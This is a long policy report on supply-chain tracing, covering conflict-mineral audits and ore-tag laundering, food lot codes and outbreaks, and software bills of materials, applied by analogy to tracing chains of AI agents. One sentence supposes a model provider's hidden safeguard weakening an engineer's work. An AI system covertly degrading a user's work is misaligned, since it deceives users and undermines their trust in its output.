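A smelter that buys from high-risk areas must check whether each mine could plausibly have produced the ore sold in its name, and an auditor reviews that check. Global Witness points out that a mine may supply several smelters, and that neither the smelters nor their auditors usually know how much the others bought. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a month, and smugglers use its name to sell 8 tonnes a month to each of three smelters. Each auditor sees a plausible 8 tonnes, and only someone who can add up all three purchases would see that the total, 24 tonnes, is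 more than the mine can produce.

All eight smelters that bought Rwandan coltan passed their audits in 2024 and 2025. Global Witness believes at least four of them had probably processed conflict coltan from the DRC. RMI rejects the claim that its audits cannot ensure smelters are conflict free, and replied that ore can sit in a warehouse for more than a year, so an audit might not cover a 2024 shipment until 2026. The delay could explain why an auditor missed a particular shipment, but it does not solve the problem of mines with several customers.

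Smelters treat their sources as trade secrets, so audit programs often tell electronics companies only whether a smelter buys from high-risk countries, or give one combined list of countries for all the smelters in the program. A phone maker therefore has to accept the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence. In 2016, GAO warned that Congress did not know how accurate companies' audits and other checks were. It recommended that the Department of Commerce assess the independent audits, but the department had not done so by February 2023.

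Tracing metal through smelters also depends on the smelters agreeing to audits. Some have left the audit programs, arguing that many of their direct customers are not subject to the SEC rule. A large electronics company can threaten to stop using metal from an unaudited smelter, but a small one has little influence over a smelter several tiers up its supply chain.

### What tracing cost

Before the rule took effect, the SEC initially put its cost at $71.2 million, while the National Association of Manufacturers predicted $9 billion to $16 billion. Tulane University's *Economic Impact of Dodd Frank Conflict Minerals Provisions* judged the SEC's figure too low, partly because it left out many of the companies that would have to do the work, and the manufacturers' figure too high because it overcounted suppliers.

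According to GAO, the SEC raised its estimate of compliance costs when it adopted the rule, to $3–4 billion at first and $207–609 million a year after that. Schwartz and Nelson (2019), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule*, call the initial estimate baseless because the SEC relied on unsuitable economic models and data.

More recently, two Republican members of Congress who want to end or change the rule put companies' spending at $709 million and six million staff hours, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026). That would average about $537,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014. The period isn't given, but even if companies spent all $709 million in the first year, it would be less than a quarter of the SEC's lowest estimate of the initial cost.

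Tracing is also expensive at the mines, many of which are remote and dangerous to visit. A DRC official told GAO that inspectors had reached only about two-thirds of the country's small mines between 2017 and 2021. One estimate put the cost of legally transporting and exporting gold from small mines at 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province. A smuggler who avoids these costs can offer miners a better price.

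### How many companies found the origin

The first filings revealed very little about where the metal came from. In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (2016), Yong Kim and Gerald Davis analyzed the reports of more than 1,300 companies. Almost 80% could not determine the country of origin, and only 1% could confidently declare themselves conflict free. Companies that operated in many countries or had large, scattered supply chains were less likely to do so. In *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains* (2015), Sarfaty found that only about 7% of companies reported strong due diligence in 2014.

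GAO's annual samples show some improvement. The table gives the percentage of companies that reached each conclusion after their first inquiry, before any due diligence:

| Filing year | May be from the DRC or its neighbors | From elsewhere, or from scrap | Total with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4% | 26% | 30% |
| 2015 | 29% | 20% | 49% |
| 2016 | 25% | 24% | 49% |
| 2017 | 32% | 21% | 53% |
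| 2018 | 38% | 18% | 56% |
| 2019 | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| 2020 | 42% | 16% | 58% |
| 2021 | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| 2022 | 35% | 15% | 51% |
| 2023 | 47% | 16% | 63% |

The components may not add up to the total because of rounding, and each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The total doubled between 2014 and 2023, but the whole increase came from companies reporting that their metal *may* have come from the region. Such a report is useful as a warning, but it does not identify the country or mine the metal came from.

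Due diligence seldom established whether a company's metal came from the region. Of the companies that carried it out in 2023, about 62% still could not determine the origin, another 33% concluded that their metal may have come from the region, and none could rule it out. The previous year's edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals* reported that 53% could not determine the origin, but a difference that small could be due to sampling.

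Only 15% of companies reported that they could tell whether their metal had financed armed groups, and all of them concluded that it had not. No company in GAO's sample of 100 filings had therefore traced its metal to an armed group.

### Tags on smuggled ore

The International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI) is the main tracing scheme at the mine end of the chain. The International Tin Association set it up in 2009, and a tantalum industry association later joined. At an approved mine, government agents attach a numbered tag to each bag of ore. The tag is meant to show later buyers which mine the ore came from.

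Tagging is vulnerable because a tag identifies only the bag, and someone can put different ore in it. Global Witness' *The ITSCI laundromat* draws on visits to more than ten mining areas in the eastern DRC and interviews with over 90 people. It reports that agents tagged ore from unapproved mines, including some that armed groups occupied, as if it came from approved ones. Global Witness' *ITSCI is Unwilling to Address Failures of its Due Diligence Scheme* (2022) reports that about 90% of the tagged minerals in one major mining area and about 80% in another came from illicit sources in early 2021.

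ITSCI rejected the allegations. In Mining Weekly's *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence*, it said that it had recorded 1,300 incidents in 2021 and encouraged companies to resolve them. In a longer reply, ITSCI (2022) accused Global Witness of selective reporting and exaggeration. The incident reports show that ITSCI looks for problems and finds some, but not what share of tagged ore is genuine, which was the point in dispute.

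The fighting around Rubaya tested the scheme again. ITSCI stopped tagging there in December 2023, so no Rubaya coltan should have carried its tags after that. United Nations experts estimated that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes a month from the area to Rwanda between May and October 2024. They called it the region's largest contamination of mineral supply chains in a decade. Four traders told Global Witness that their smuggled coltan ended up with ITSCI tags. They and other smugglers described several ways of getting them:

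- An exporter in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, puts tags on the bags when the ore arrives.
- A smuggler phones the Rwandan mining authorities, who bring as many tags as he needs.
- A trader picks up tags at a town on the Congolese side of the border.

In every case the tag number can be genuine and the paperwork complete, much as a stolen signing key produces a valid signature on a false record.

ITSCI doubts the UN estimate of 120 tonnes a month, because its tagged exports of tantalum ore grew by only about 300 tonnes in 2024. At the UN's rate, smugglers would have brought in 960 tonnes between May and December. For both figures to be right, the other 660 tonnes must have replaced ore that exporters were already tagging, or left Rwanda without tags. Global Witness suspects both, noting that smuggling was common before M23 took the mines and that other countries recorded importing more coltan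 from Rwanda than Rwanda recorded exporting.

Data on how much each mine produced and sold could help settle this, but ITSCI refused to share it with Global Witness, citing confidentiality. A test developed by German researchers could also help by using ore's chemical composition to identify where it was mined, but Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use the test and questions its reliability.

ITSCI has suspended or expelled six coltan exporters since 2024, but later readmitted two. Philbert Trading Minerals began working with a rival scheme, Better Mining, the same month ITSCI suspended it. When ITSCI suspended another exporter, Sunrise Metal Company, a new company with the same address began selling coltan to three of Sunrise's former customers. Better Mining denies tagging conflict coltan and asked Global Witness for more detailed evidence.

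Much of Global Witness's evidence comes from anonymous traders, and companies such as the trading firm Halcyon reasonably object that Global Witness has not tied specific shipments to Rubaya. But the traders' accounts fit the UN findings and the growth in Rwanda's official coltan exports, which were more than 2.5 times as high in 2025 as in 2021. In September 2026, Amnesty International also reported that M23 had trafficked gold and coltan to Rwanda, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026).

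### Violence and jobs around the mines

The rule was supposed to reduce violence, but GAO found no evidence that it lowered either the number of violent events or the chance of one. Using records from 2004 to 2022, GAO compared parts of the eastern DRC that the rule was likely to affect strongly with parts where it mattered less.

Violence also spread to areas with small gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the rule was associated with a 43% to 95% increase in the chance of a violent event in a given month, compared with before the law. Gold is easier to smuggle and harder to trace than the other three metals, and most Congolese gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule does not cover. Armed groups that lost income from other mines therefore had a reason to fight over gold.

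GAO describes several academic studies with similar results. Jeffrey Bloem found in 2023 that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. The number of workers at the tantalum, tin and tungsten mines he studied fell by 42% to 51%, and he suggests that some miners who lost their income joined armed groups. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found in 2017 that armed groups became more likely to loot and attack civilians, possibly to replace lost mining income.

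These studies have trouble separating the effects of the US law from those of a Congolese mining ban. In September 2010, just after Congress passed the law, the DRC's president banned mining in three eastern provinces until March 2011. GAO used the area of the ban to help define which territories the law affected, so some of the harm may have come from the ban. The SEC also disputed some of GAO's methods, but GAO's adjustments did not materially change the results.

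There is some evidence of benefits too. A 2024 study by Bok Baik and colleagues found that after companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely around tantalum, tin and tungsten mines, though more likely around gold mines. In a 2020 study, households in areas with tracing schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers but did not feel safer. Tracing may have made some mines less attractive to armed groups, but these groups had other ways to raise money, such as roadblocks, kidnapping and taxes on crops.

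### Whether to keep the rule

On June 2, 2026, Representatives French Hill and Bill Huizenga asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They argued that it had failed to produce reliable information about armed groups, had harmed people in the region and had helped China increase its control over minerals in Central Africa. The law allows the president to waive or revise the requirements for national security reasons. Companies' latest filings had been due the day before, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), although the SEC's enforcement of the due diligence rules was still limited.

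The International Energy Agency (IEA) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose guidance most companies follow when they trace minerals, had similar worries about supply but drew the opposite conclusion, that secure supply chains for critical minerals require traceability. In a joint study, they warned in September that concentrated supply and growing trade restrictions were discouraging investment and leaving countries vulnerable (Arnoldi, 2026, *OECD, IEA say traceability is imperative for secure critical mineral supply chains*).

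GAO's figures support Hill and Huizenga's complaint about the quality of the information, but their argument about China is a less convincing reason to stop collecting it. Six of the eight smelters Global Witness identified are in China, and a company that does not know which smelters its metal comes from cannot tell how badly a Chinese export ban would affect it. The president could keep the requirement to name smelters and drop the parts of the filing that rarely produce an answer.

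### Model providers as smelters

The nearest equivalent of a smelter in a chain of agents is a model provider. A few large companies run the leading closed models and receive requests from many operators' agents. Large cloud companies are in a similar position because they rent out the servers that agents run on. If these companies had to keep signed records, investigators could trace many agents without relying on every small operator to keep good logs.

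A model provider would be a better chokepoint than a smelter in one way, because it can keep a separate record of every call. For the flight booking, it could record which model answered each request from the agency's agent, when, and for which account. A smelter mixes ore from many mines, and its audit covers the company's general practices, so the audit cannot show where the tantalum in one capacitor came from.

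However, all the tantalum in a capacitor passes through a smelter, while a flight booking never passes through the model provider. The provider returns text or a proposed tool call, and the airline's software carries out the purchase. The provider's record would show what the model proposed, but not whether the traveler approved it or what the agent did with it. If the three agents used three different providers, each provider would see only part of the task. Investigators could combine the records if every call carried the same trace identifier.

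A model provider may not know who its real customer is, either, because unofficial resellers of model access hide their customers. Global Witness suspects that some Rwandan exporters similarly hide where their ore comes from by selling it through trading companies that have the same owners as the exporters.

Large model providers are also easier to avoid than smelters. Extracting tantalum takes an industrial plant that uses high heat and acid, but running an open model takes only a suitable computer. If large providers kept stricter records, operators who wanted to avoid tracing could switch to open models, much as armed groups turned to gold. Cloud companies' records would help trace operators who rented servers, but not those who used their own machines.

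Providers can also be at fault, as Anthropic could have been if its hidden safeguard had weakened an engineer's work. In that case, the provider's record of its own actions would be no more trustworthy than a smelter's own paperwork, but an investigator could ask for a hardware attestation or a proof of inference for a disputed call.

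## Food: tracing lots one step at a time

Most foods have no chokepoint like the smelters, so food law requires almost every company in the chain to record who supplied its food and who bought it. When people fall ill, investigators combine these records to trace the food.

### One step back, one step forward

The European Union adopted this approach in its General Food Law of 2002. William Fry's *Traceability in the Food Chain* (2013) traces the law to several food crises in the 1990s, above all BSE, or mad cow disease. Article 18 of *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) requires traceability "at all stages of production, processing and distribution". According to the European Commission's *Safety requirements*, this means a business must be able to identify its immediate supplier and immediate customer. Shops don't have to record which consumers bought what.

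Mondaq's *Commission Issues Guidance on the Implementation of Regulation 178/2002* explains that the Commission asks each business for two links: which products came from which suppliers, and which products went to which customers. Neither link connects a particular delivery to a particular sale. A bakery that buys flour from three mills can name the mills and all its customers without knowing which mill's flour went into a particular loaf.

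The United States passed a similar requirement the same year in the Bioterrorism Act. *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes the rules that followed. Companies must record the name, address and phone number of each supplier, customer and transporter, along with dates, quantities and a description of the food. Manufacturers, processors and packers must also record the lot number, which identifies one production batch, but only if the batch has one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require companies to hand over the records within 24 hours if it reasonably believes a food is a serious threat to health. Farms are exempt, and so are shops with ten or fewer full-time employees.

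This arrangement puts little burden on each company, since no company has to know anything about its suppliers' suppliers. The investigator has to trace the lot by asking one company after another, and the search can end if a single company can't answer.

### Forty products from the supermarket

The inspector general's staff tested the system in 2007. They bought ten kinds of food, including eggs, flour, yogurt and tomatoes, in each of four cities. They asked each shop who had supplied the food, then asked that supplier the same question, and continued until they reached a farm or the US border. They contacted 220 businesses, 84 of them farms.

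| Result | Products |
|---|---|
| Traced through every stage | 5 (three cartons of eggs, a yogurt and a bottle of water) |
| Likely companies identified, but not the product's actual route | 31 |
| At least one company had no information about possible sources | 4 (a tomato, a bag of ice, a fruit juice and a bottle of water) |

Even five out of 40 overstates how well the staff could trace products, because three of the five were cartons of eggs that had gone straight from a farm to a shop, with only one step to trace. Of the 36 products that were not eggs, the staff traced two.

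For the 31 products in the middle group, most companies could give only a range of deliveries that might have included the item. The company that stored the wheat for one bag of flour had to list every farm that had supplied it during the previous harvest season.

The law did not require companies to keep much of the missing information. None of the 21 retailers interviewed recorded lot numbers, and neither did 30 of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage companies; none of them had to. Among the 38 processors, packers and manufacturers, two broke the rules by not recording lot numbers they had printed on the product, and two more had no lot numbers to record. Six of the 40 products reached the shelf without a lot number. For three of these, all tomatoes, the packer had labelled the case but not the fruit inside.

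Mixing also made it harder to trace food to a single farm. Of 37 facilities that bought directly from farms, 15 combined produce from more than ten farms, and almost half of those combined produce from at least 100. A manager at a grain storage company estimated that contaminated grain from one farm could put millions of bags of flour at risk. A lot number on each bag would lead investigators to the right batch, but it wouldn't show which farm the contaminated grain came from.

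Of the 118 companies that had to keep records, 70 could not supply all the required contact details, and half of the retail managers had never heard of the requirement. Better compliance would not have changed the main result much, because the staff could already identify the likely companies for 36 of the 40 products. The staff had bought too few products to represent the whole food supply, and they had to take each company's word that its list of suppliers was complete.

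The USDA Economic Research Service's *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply* distinguishes between how far back a system traces a product and how precisely it identifies that product. Tracing under the 2002 rules went most of the way back to the farm but was too imprecise to follow one bag of flour.

### A lot code that travels with the food

Congress ordered a more precise tracing system for riskier foods in section 204 of the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011. The FDA issued the rule in November 2022. Utah Produce Safety's *FDA Food Traceability Rule (FSMA 204)* lists the produce it covers as fresh leafy greens, melons, peppers, tomatoes, cucumbers, herbs, sprouts and tropical tree fruits. The rule also covers foods such as eggs, certain cheeses, fish and nut butters, and prepared foods that contain a listed food in the same form, such as a salad with fresh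 cucumber.

The FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* names seven "critical tracking events" at which companies must make a record: harvesting, cooling, initial packing, the first receipt of fish on land, shipping, receiving, and transformation, which includes processing, mixing and repacking. For shredded lettuce, the main records might be:

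| Event | Company | Main data | Lot code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | Farm | Crop, field, quantity, date and recipient | None yet |
| Initial packing | Packer | Farm, product, quantity and date | Assigns L-10 |
| Transformation | Processor | Lots used, new product, quantity and date | Turns L-10 and L-11 into S-7 |
| Receiving and shipping | Distributor | Supplier, customer, quantity and dates | Keeps S-7 |
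| Receiving | Restaurant | Supplier, quantity and date | Keeps S-7 |

A company that only ships or stores the food must not change the code. Each later record must also identify the company that assigned the code, so investigators can skip the companies in between. Suppose the lettuce passes from a farm to a packer, a processor, two distributors and a restaurant. With one-step-back records, investigators need answers from five companies to reach the farm. With the lot code, the restaurant's record leads directly to the processor, the processor's record to the packer, and the packer's record to the farm. If every company takes a full 24 hours to answer, the search takes three days instead of five.

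The 24-hour deadline applies unless the FDA agrees to another reasonable time. During an outbreak, most companies must send the data as a sortable spreadsheet. Each company needs a written plan describing how it keeps its records, and farms must include a map with the coordinates of each field.

### The cost of scanning every case

When it issued the rule, the FDA estimated the cost at roughly $600 million a year and the health benefits at roughly $800 million. Both estimates ranged from about $60 million to more than $2 billion, so it is unclear whether the benefits exceed the costs. The FDA also assumed that the rule would cut traceback time by more than 80%, which depends heavily on companies passing on the right lot code. PolicyRisk, which summarizes regulatory notices, reports that a revised FDA estimate added about 4.2 million hours of paperwork.

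Distribution centers, which break up large deliveries and send smaller ones to shops, have raised some of the strongest objections. The FDA's *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement*, a discussion paper for a public meeting in June 2026, describes how one pallet may contain several lots, which workers mix further as they restock the shelves from which they fill orders. Some centers told the agency that they would have to scan every case to know which lots they had shipped.

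They have proposed recording a range of possible codes instead. The FDA gives an example of a related idea, in which a center's software infers that a shipment to a shop contains ten boxes each of lots 5, 6 and 7, and the center adds that lots 4 and 8 might be in it too. If the shop's customers fell ill, investigators would have to check five lots instead of three. If lot 8 were contaminated, the shop would have to look for boxes it probably never received. The FDA has asked how to keep such ranges from becoming too broad.

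Items sold singly raise the same problem as the tomatoes in 2007. The lot code is usually on the case, so when a distributor opens the case to send a few items to a small shop, those items arrive without the code.

Retailers and restaurants want more flexibility, but relief for them can create work for others. Western Growers, a trade association of fresh produce farmers, warns in *FDA Seeks Input on Traceability Flexibilities* (2026) that more flexibility could change what growers and shippers have to do.

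### Delay until 2028

Companies originally had until January 20, 2026, to comply. The FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025) proposed moving the date to July 20, 2028, because of concerns that companies needed more time. Even the few that were nearly ready depended on suppliers who were not. For example, a restaurant can record a lot code only if its distributor sends it.

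Brian Ronholm of Consumer Reports objected that a small part of the industry had pushed for the delay "despite having 15 years to prepare", according to Tri-State Livestock News. In Section 780 of a funding law, Congress then barred the FDA from enforcing the rule before the new date and told the agency to look for more flexible ways to track lots.

The rule has also narrowed in 2026. The FDA exempted certain cottage cheese products, the National Law Review reports. In October, Beach (2026) reported in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* that the agency planned guidance exempting some restaurants and other businesses with annual revenue of $250,000 to $1 million.

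### The lettuce outbreak of 2026

Shredded iceberg lettuce caused an outbreak of Cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhea. The FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) reports 12,883 laboratory-confirmed cases, 570 hospitalizations and two deaths. Many of the patients had eaten at the restaurant chain Taco Bell. Michigan health officials analyzed what 190 of these patients had eaten, and 90% reported eating iceberg lettuce.

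The FDA then worked backwards from the restaurants where people had eaten before becoming ill, and the trails converged on one processor, Taylor Farms de Mexico. The company recalled its lettuce from central Mexico on July 17.

When there are many victims, convergence on a common supplier can make up for imprecise records. Suppose a region has 20 lettuce suppliers, and each restaurant can narrow its source to three of them, the actual source of the contaminated lettuce and two others at random. After one restaurant, two innocent suppliers are still suspects. The expected number of innocent suspects falls to about 0.2 after a second restaurant and 0.002 after a fourth. Real lists are less random, since a large supplier appears on many of them whether or not its lettuce is contaminated.

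Tests on the food itself helped less. On July 18, the FDA announced a positive result for a sample of the company's lettuce, but withdrew it the next day as a false positive, leaving the agency with no confirmed positive product sample at that point. *Investigation Update* (2026), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that genetic tests on samples from patients showed that the parasites were related, which supported a common source. These tests could not have identified the processor without the shipping records.

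Marler (2026), in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, argues that the lot code is the only part of the FDA's rule that makes tracing faster. Marler, a lawyer for many of the victims, blames much of the delay in this case on records that "likely" lacked a matching code between packer and restaurant. Marler infers this from the length of the investigation, but there was at least one other cause of delay, since health officials can take up to six weeks to link a patient to a Cyclospora outbreak. Still, the CDC reports more than 1,000 infections in a single day at the peak, so saving even a few days could have prevented many illnesses.

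In August, a group of consumer organizations cited the outbreak when it asked Congress to end the delay (Beach, 2026, *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*). The current funding law expires on December 11, and Congress has to decide whether to renew Section 780. Marler is mostly worried about the flexible lot tracking. He considers the ban on enforcement redundant because the FDA had already moved the date. But the FDA describes its extension as a proposal, so the ban may matter more than he thinks.

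### Mangoes in 2.2 seconds

A trial at Walmart suggested that tracing could be far faster still. In 2016, Frank Yiannas, then the company's head of food safety, gave his staff a packet of sliced mangoes and asked them where the fruit had come from. They took six days, 18 hours and 26 minutes to answer. Walmart and IBM then built a tracing system on a blockchain, a shared append-only record that several organizations can keep copies of. The system returned the answer in 2.2 seconds.

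The two times measure different jobs. In the first test, staff had to find and connect the records. Before the second, cooperating suppliers had already entered the data in a common format, so the system only had to look it up. An ordinary shared database could have done the lookup about as quickly. Still, the trial showed how much time investigators lose to scattered records, and saving that time would matter in an outbreak.

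The trial did not show what it would cost to enter the data at every farm and packing house, or what would happen if a supplier refused. Walmart is an unusually powerful customer, so a small grocer could not expect the same cooperation. The trial also did not test whether the entries were true. If a packer had entered the wrong farm, the 2.2-second trace would have returned that farm.

Yiannas later became a deputy commissioner at the FDA, where he helped lead its work on the traceability rule. The rule cannot require a blockchain, because the 2011 law bars the agency from prescribing particular technologies for keeping the records.

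### Horse in the lasagne

In Europe's 2013 horsemeat scandal, the food did not match its records. That January, Ireland's food safety authority announced that it had tested 27 beef burger products from ordinary shops and found horse DNA in ten and pig DNA in 23. Nine of the ten contained very little horse meat, but in a burger from the supermarket chain Tesco, the amount was equal to 29% of the beef.

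Other companies and governments began testing, and in February the frozen-food company Findus found horse in its beef lasagne. Of 18 products it tested, 11 contained between 60% and 100% horse. French investigators followed the meat back along this route:

1. Abattoirs in Romania sold it as horse, which was legal.
2. Draap, a trading company registered in Cyprus and run by a Dutch trader, sold it to Spanghero, a meat company in France.
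3. Spanghero sold it as beef to a factory in Luxembourg that belonged to the French company Comigel.
4. The factory made it into lasagne for Findus, which sold it in British supermarkets.

One-step-back records worked fairly well once people knew there was something to trace. French officials described the route about a week after Findus's results became public. But the records hadn't exposed the fraud while it was happening. After the meat became "beef" on Spanghero's paperwork, the factory could correctly record Spanghero as its supplier, and Findus could correctly record where its lasagne came from. In 2019, a Paris court convicted the Dutch trader and a former Spanghero director of fraud.

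EU countries then carried out a coordinated round of tests and also collected results from food companies:

| Test | Samples | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Horse DNA in beef products, by national authorities | 4,144 | 193 (4.7%) |
| Horse DNA, by food companies | 7,951 | 110 (1.4%) |
| Phenylbutazone in horsemeat, by national authorities | 3,115 | 16 (0.5%) |

Phenylbutazone is a painkiller for horses that is banned from human food. The authorities counted a beef product as positive only if it contained more than about 1% horse meat, since traces can come from shared equipment. These figures may understate how common the fraud had been, because shops had already withdrawn many suspect products.

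DNA tests suit this kind of fraud because the evidence stays in the meat. They can show that a burger contains horse, but not whether a cow ate organic feed. The USDA Economic Research Service warns that qualities such as organic production are especially open to fraud because they are so hard to verify.

### Lots, traces and fingerprints

The trace identifier that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose is the closest thing to a lot code in a chain of agents. By analogy with the FDA's rule, an agent that only passes on a task should keep the identifier it received, and an agent that has to start a new trace should record the old identifier beside the new one, as a lettuce processor does with its lots. The booking agency could then use its own numbering, and the airline's records would still be linked to the traveler's.

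The lot code also leads to the company that assigned it. If a trace identifier did the same, an investigator at the airline could go directly to the company hosting the traveler's agent, even if the agency refused to help. But the airline would also learn more about the traveler. Cost is a weaker objection than it is for food, because software can copy an identifier into every message, while tracking food lots can require opening pallets.

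Agents mix their inputs too. Suppose the traveler's agent asks three agencies for fares and combines their answers into one recommendation with a false price. If her agent kept the three answers, an investigator could check whether an agency supplied the price or her agent introduced it, whereas nobody can separate flour after milling. If her agent kept only the recommendation, all three agencies would remain under suspicion, like the farms that may have supplied the bag of flour. A gateway that logs its list of possible models, but not the one that answered, creates the same uncertainty as a distributor's range of lot codes.

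Convergence would help only with faults that affect many people, because investigators would need several cases to compare. If hundreds of travelers got business-class tickets they had not asked for, investigators could look for an agent or model that their bookings had in common, even with poor logs.

Like DNA tests, model fingerprint tests examine the product instead of its paperwork, but they are much less conclusive about a single item. They are also easier to cheat, because a reseller may recognize the test and substitute a better model. The Irish inspectors took burgers from ordinary shops, so the manufacturer had no chance to substitute better ones. Similarly, fingerprint questions that resemble normal use are harder for a reseller to recognize as a test.

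## Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, like the ingredients list on a food package. Most programs use packages that other people wrote, called dependencies. Those packages have dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies, so a company may sell code from hundreds of authors it has never dealt with. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls an SBOM "a nested inventory" because each component can have its own SBOM.

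### What the list contains

In July 2021, a US government agency published seven minimum fields for an SBOM: the supplier of each component, its name, its version, another unique identifier, how it depends on other components, who wrote the SBOM, and when. For the airline's reservation system in the flight example, a short SBOM might look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.3",
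  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2021-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "authors": [{"name": "Example Airline Software"}],
    "component": {"type": "application", "bom-ref": "reservations",
                  "name": "reservations", "version": "4.2"}
  },
  "components": [
    {"type": "library", "bom-ref": "fare-search",
     "supplier": {"name": "Example Fares"},
     "name": "fare-search", "version": "1.8",
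     "purl": "pkg:maven/com.example/fare-search@1.8"},
    {"type": "library", "bom-ref": "log4j-core",
     "supplier": {"name": "Apache Software Foundation"},
     "name": "log4j-core", "version": "2.14.1",
     "purl": "pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1"}
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    {"ref": "reservations", "dependsOn": ["fare-search"]},
    {"ref": "fare-search", "dependsOn": ["log4j-core"]}
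  ]
}
```

CycloneDX is one of the two common SBOM formats, along with SPDX. The `purl` is a standard identifier that programs can look up in databases of known flaws. The last block shows that the reservation system uses a fare-search package, which uses Log4j.

Log4j is a free package that Java programs use to write logs. A flaw made public in December 2021 let attackers take over a server by getting Log4j to record a specially written piece of text. Many programs contained Log4j, often as a transitive dependency, without their owners knowing. An airline with the SBOM above could have searched it for `log4j-core` and found version 2.14.1, which had the flaw. Without an SBOM, it would have had to ask each of its software suppliers or search its own servers. An SBOM of only the top-level dependencies would have listed the fare-search package but not Log4j.

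### Inventories, build records and logs

An SBOM lists what may run. Other records show how someone built the software, or what it did:

| Record | What it could show about the flight | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | The reservation system contains Log4j 2.14.1 | Whether Log4j ran during the booking |
| Signed build provenance | The airline's build service made version 4.2 from a particular copy of the source code | Whether that source code was safe |
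| Run-time record | The airline's agent created a booking at 2:06 p.m. | Which packages the agent's software contained |

In-toto is one of two widely used systems for build provenance. A project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps for producing the software and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files. A customer can then check that the files leaving one step are the same ones that entered the next. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) notes that this lets users verify the supply chain from the start of a project to its deployment.

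SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can trust such records. Its first build level requires a record of the build. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the developers' build scripts, so that a developer cannot easily forge the record.

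SBOMs also differ depending on when they are made. *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes six types, from a design SBOM for software not yet built to a runtime SBOM for software in use. A runtime SBOM comes closest to a log, but it lists the components in a running system without linking them to a particular request.

Lists can also miss components that do run. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) studied more than 3,500 Docker Hub images (packaged programs ready to run) and found that 51% had at least one package installed by hand. Prominent SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of these installations and failed to identify 22.7% of the packages that ran.

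### The rise and retreat of the US mandate

President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity led to the seven minimum fields and to a separate duty for companies that sold software to the government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memos in 2022 and 2023 telling federal agencies to obtain attestations from these companies. In March 2024, the White House approved a common form, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

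These attestations were much weaker evidence than a signed record of a build. On the form, a supplier stated that it followed government guidance on secure development, but did not describe how it had made any particular copy of the software.

The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Then, on January 23, 2026, OMB withdrew both memos. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also objected that the old policy neglected insecure hardware.

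OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) still lets agencies include a contract clause requiring the supplier to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the clause should specify an SBOM of the system as it runs in production. Such an SBOM is more useful for tracing than one made from source code, but each agency decides whether to ask for it.

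CISA and 17 other agencies, most of them outside the United States, published new minimum elements for SBOMs on July 29, 2026, increasing the number of fields from seven to 17. The additions include a hash of each component, its license, the SBOM author's signature, the tool that made the SBOM, and whether the author made it before, during or after the build. The minimum in the 2021 version was top-level dependencies, while the new minimum is every component, including transitive dependencies. An author who leaves a field blank should state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

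The document creates no new requirements. The recommended SBOM has become more detailed, but federal pressure to produce one has eased.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM for each product with digital elements, meaning software and connected devices, sold in the EU. The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format, and the manufacturer must keep it with the product's technical documentation.

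The Act entered into force on December 10, 2024. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to start reporting actively exploited flaws on September 11, 2026, and to meet most of its other requirements, including the SBOM, from December 11, 2027.

The Act requires the SBOM to cover "at the very least" the top-level dependencies. A manufacturer could comply with a list that includes the fare-search package but omits Log4j, although the same list would be incomplete under CISA's new guidance. The Act does not require manufacturers to publish the SBOM. Regulators can ask to see it, but an airline that buys reservation software has no right to it under the Act. If another vulnerability like the one in Log4j is found, the airline might still have to write to its supplier and wait for an answer.

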